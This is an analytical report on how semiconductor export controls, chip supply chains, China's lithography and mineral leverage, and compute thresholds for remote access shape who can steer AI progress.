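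TSMC responded by halting some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That would leave Chinese designers mostly with 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and without HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung has also suspended some deliveries, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The suspensions include smartphone chips, but an industry source expects Washington to grant licences for those after a delay.

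American export rules also affect chip designers outside China. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* reports that TSMC has paused some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checks them. Designers based in Israel can't get the "authorized" status open to those in Taiwan and many allied countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Taiwanese fab may need an American licence to deliver advanced chips to the Israeli company that designed them, unless the American government has approved that company individually.

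The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions between pre-approved parties. Davidson and colleagues expect the Gulf states to gain power if factories drive progress, but a Gulf state needs American permission to fill its data centres with American-designed chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets the agency approve exports of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and similar chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify that making these chips won't take foundry capacity anywhere in the world away from equally or more advanced chips for American users. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, so the American government is in effect setting priorities for factories in another country.

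The US government also has influence over American chip companies. It took a 10% stake in Intel in 2025, though without a seat on the board. The Straits Times reported that President Trump helped secure Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026.

Allied governments have some power of their own. The Netherlands has never licensed the export of an EUV machine to China. It has required licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines since 2023 and extended this to two older models in 2024. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in 2023. Both countries acted under American pressure, but the United States needed their cooperation because it can't make an EUV machine itself. They can block a sale more easily than they can make the United States accept one it opposes.

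### What export controls have done to China

American export controls on advanced chips began in October 2022 and have since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. A January 2026 rule loosened them by letting China buy up to half as many of each approved chip as are shipped to American customers. If Americans bought 600,000 of a chip, Chinese buyers could get up to 300,000, or a third of the two countries' total. A November rule then made it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chips made abroad or to rent American ones there.

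According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the controls have slowed China in the short term. Chinese chip companies have faced supply delays and steep price increases, and some have cut staff or postponed factories. The controls have held back China's work on the most advanced chips and pushed it towards older technology. But they have also led China to spend heavily on replacing Western suppliers, so China may become less vulnerable to such controls over time. Chinese researchers now publish twice as many papers on chip design as American researchers do.

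This judgement is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, because it is hard to separate how much the controls slowed Chinese chipmakers from the effects of everything else, and nobody can observe how far the companies would have got without the controls.

In July 2026, China began producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. These use light with a longer wavelength than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines do, and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expects only limited commercial use at first. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, thinks this may be the start of a second chip supply chain, separate from the Western one.

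EUV is much further off. A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype light source in autumn 2026 without turning it on, and claimed an output of over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware points out that the company seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures what is left after the mirrors have collected it. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine.

The company hopes to sell its source in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He says China announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years ago, but he hasn't yet heard of anyone using it in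 mass production.

A Huawei executive has confirmed that China is developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Meanwhile, Huawei is rearranging circuits to shorten signal paths and expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Even if Huawei succeeds, it will be three years behind TSMC's A14 process on density, which does not measure how many chips Huawei can make or how much power they will use.

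China has partly made up for scarce chips with better algorithms, as DeepSeek did, but this would work much less well after a shift. The same export controls would hold China back more, and China would have even more reason to replace ASML and TSMC. ASML's finance chief has already warned that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

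### China's control of minerals

China already has power over the supply chain, even without a shift to factory-led progress. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip controls. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, after a trade truce, and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

During the suspension, exporters still need general licences and the ban on sales to American military users continues, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explains in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher quoted in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, calls the extension a sign of goodwill. But it lasts only two months,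 which suggests that China also wants to be able to threaten the ban again. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and China has warned of countermeasures against the November chip rule.

China's export controls, which covered rare earths among other things, already helped make the US government back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times.

China's leverage over refined materials such as gallium doesn't last as long as a monopoly on EUV machines. A ban raises prices, which makes it profitable for other countries to start refining. Chipmakers also use only small amounts of gallium, which they can stockpile. For perhaps a few years, though, China could disrupt parts of the industry that American licensing cannot replace. More than one government can therefore interrupt even a supply chain under strong American influence.

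### Counting chips, copying algorithms

A regulator who wants to know where AI progress is coming from would find it far easier to follow hardware than algorithms. An algorithm can spread through a paper, a stolen file or an engineer who changes jobs. Even a finished AI model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at 8 bits each, fits on a one-terabyte disk. Advanced chips, by contrast, come from a few factories, and the most advanced ones require machines that ASML ships only by the dozen.

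American export rules reflect this. The November rule extended the controls on chips but formally removed a control on exporting the trained weights of AI models, which had never been enforced. Politics may explain part of that choice, since the previous administration introduced the control on weights.

The rule also covers chips that customers use over the internet. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to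 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. By the same arithmetic, the limit is only about 210 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

750 H100s at 30% utilisation can do about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year. Leading developers now use far more than that to train a single model, so the limit is low enough to matter.

Limits like this would stay effective for longer if progress shifted from algorithms to chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a company that stays at the limit has 27 times as much effective compute after three years, whereas it would have no more than before if algorithms had stopped improving. Better chips don't loosen the limit, because the formula counts each chip's speed.

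Enforcing the limit is harder than calculating it. At 700 watts each, 750 H100s draw about half a megawatt, which would be easy to hide inside an ordinary commercial data centre, while a one-gigawatt site is impossible to hide. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which would help regulators find large sites but probably not small ones.

Inspectors also have to know who is using the chips and for what. The American rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, for example, and inspectors can't tell those from other AI systems by counting processors. Customers can hide behind intermediaries, so the government expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers.

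Smuggling is another problem for a system that relies on knowing where the chips are. Tom's Hardware reports unproven suspicions that smugglers diverted $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and unnamed sources put the number of smuggled chips at 1.5 million. Together, the figures imply a price of about $5,000 per chip, far less than a leading AI processor costs, so they probably cover different things or at least one is wrong. Either figure would still mean smuggling on a large scale.

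### Chips that are already installed

Suppliers can refuse to sell new chips, but this gives them limited power in the short run because the chips they have already sold keep working. A developer with a large data centre could go on training and running AI for years after losing access to TSMC.

The effect of losing access to new AI compute depends on who loses it. Suppose a country with 10% of the world's AI compute can't buy any more, while everyone else's stock keeps doubling every seven months, as the world total has since 2022. After two years, the others have nearly 11 times as much as before, and the country's share has fallen to about 1%. It has lost nearly all of its influence over further AI progress, even though its own AI is no worse than before.

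If a war or an earthquake in Taiwan cut off new chips for everyone, each owner's share of the world's AI chips would stay roughly the same. The richest AI developers would therefore lose relatively little ground to competitors, at least until the old chips wore out. Owners of the existing chips, most of them American, could extend their lead only through better software. That would bring back the concentration of power that Davidson and colleagues associate with software-led progress.

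Governments are trying to extend their control to installed chips. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre that starts renting enough computing power to Chinese companies needs an American licence even if it bought the chips long ago for another purpose, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

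The American government can refuse to let the owner of a data centre in another country buy the next generation of chips, though it can't easily turn off the ones already installed. The threat of refusal is serious while chips are improving quickly, and it would be more serious if better algorithms could no longer make up for old hardware.
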